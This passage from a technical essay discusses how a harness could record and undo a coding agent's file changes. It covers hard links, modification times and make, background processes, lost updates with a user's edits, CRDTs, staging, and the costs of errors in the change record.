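For ordinary files, the harness could make its own hard link to `config.ini` just before operation 3, then rename that link back into place during the undo. This would restore the original file itself, with its permissions, owner, modification time and any other hard links to it intact. This works only because sed does not modify the original file.

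But restoring a file's old modification time can cause make to skip a needed rebuild. Suppose the user runs make after the script, and make generates a header from `config.ini` with port 9090. If the undo gives `config.ini` its old modification time, the header looks newer than the settings, and make doesn't regenerate it. The current time can cause the same problem if the undo gives it to `build/old.o`, because the object file may then look newer than source code that the user has edited since compiling it. A reasonable compromise might be to restore the original time on build products and use the current time for source and settings files.

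### When the script has ended but its process hasn't

If the harness closes its record when `change.sh` exits, the record will lack `late.log`, and an undo an hour later would leave that file behind. An undo after 30 seconds would seem to work, but the background process would create the log half a minute later. An extra log file is harmless, but the process could instead have written to `config.ini` and overwritten the restored settings.

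Waiting for every process to exit would solve the problem for this script but add a minute's delay. Waiting wouldn't work for a command that starts a web server, and neither would killing the process, as Bazel does.

A better rule would have the harness return the command's result when the script exits, but keep the record open until all the script's processes have ended. If the user requested an undo before then, the harness could list the running processes and offer to stop them first. If the user wanted to keep one running, the harness would have to mark the undo as provisional and continue recording. This rule still wouldn't cover work that the script had passed to a server that was already running.

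Assigning the late write to the wrong step can also affect an undo. In the YoloFS journal above, `late.log` comes after the `step-1` marker. If the agent returned to `step-1`, the undo would remove the log, even though the script that started the process writing it ran before that marker.

### When the user has edited the same file

Now suppose the script has finished and the user adds a timeout to `config.ini`:

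```
before the script     after the script     after the user's edit
port=8080             port=9090            port=9090

timeout=30
```

Restoring the pre-image would bring back port 8080 but delete the user's new line, even if the record of the script were complete and accurate.

*lost update problem humans ai agents* describes this kind of loss between a person and a coding agent. If both replace the whole file, whoever writes last erases the other's changes. The post gives examples from three editors. In one of them, Antigravity, autosave can write an empty file while the agent is still producing its text. The agent then finds that the file exists and skips the rest of its write. These examples show that such losses happen, but not how often.

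To detect the edit, the harness could save a hash of the version with `port=9090`, much as Hermes Agent keeps a ledger of what its file tools wrote. If the harness kept the full text, it could also undo just the script's change in the current file:

```
port=8080
timeout=30
```

This works because the script and the user changed different lines. If the user had changed the port to 9091, the harness would have to ask which value to keep.

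A hash can't reveal edits that the user hasn't saved. If `config.ini` is open in an editor with an unsaved edit to the timeout, the version on disk still matches the hash. The harness would restore port 8080, and the user's next save could put port 9090 back. Zed, one of the editors in the post, has an open issue about agents writing to files with unsaved changes. A harness built into the editor could check for such changes, but one running in a separate terminal usually couldn't.

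The post recommends a *conflict-free replicated data type*, or CRDT, a shared document that merges small edits from several writers. This could work well for an agent's editing tool. But sed replaces the whole file, so a program would have to compare the old and new versions to find the small edits. The post's author built a tool that connects such a document to each file it watches, but reports no tests of it.

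Staging makes an undo less likely to destroy the user's edit. YoloFS never changed the real `config.ini`, so `yolo abort` would leave the timeout in place, although a commit could overwrite it. A snapshot of the whole filesystem would be a poor substitute, because rolling it back would remove the timeout and anything else the user had saved since the snapshot. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* warns that such a rollback may discard the user's unrelated changes.

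### The costs of a wrong record

A build tool uses its record to decide whether to run a command again, while an undo uses it to decide what to restore. The same mistake can therefore have very different costs:

| Mistake in the record | Effect on a build | Effect on an undo |
|---|---|---|
| lists a file that the command didn't read | unnecessary rerun | unnecessary warning |
| misses a file that the command read | outdated result | no warning about an affected later step |
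| lists a file that the command didn't write | unnecessary rerun, or a wrong deletion during cleanup | wasted copy, or an old version restored over somebody else's edit |
| misses a file that the command wrote | incomplete cache or cleanup | possibly no old version to restore |

A false dependency slows a build, while a missed one can produce a wrong program. Once the developer notices the error, a clean build can usually fix it because the source files are still there. An undo often has to restore those source files, so if the record misses a write, their earlier contents may be lost permanently.

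fabricate's failure to record deletions shows the difference. The compiler can usually recreate `build/old.o` from its source. If the script had deleted `notes.txt` instead, the same gap would have left the user with no copy.

False writes aren't always harmless either. According to GNU, `sed -i.bak` creates a backup even if the edit changes nothing, which suggests that sed replaces the file even then. If `config.ini` contained `port = 8080` with spaces, the script's pattern wouldn't match, but the record would still list a change. Saving an extra copy of the settings would take almost no time or space, but restoring it after the user had added the timeout would delete the new line, even though the command had changed nothing. A harness should therefore save a pre-image whenever a command might change a file, but restore it automatically only if the command did change the file and nobody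 has edited the file since.
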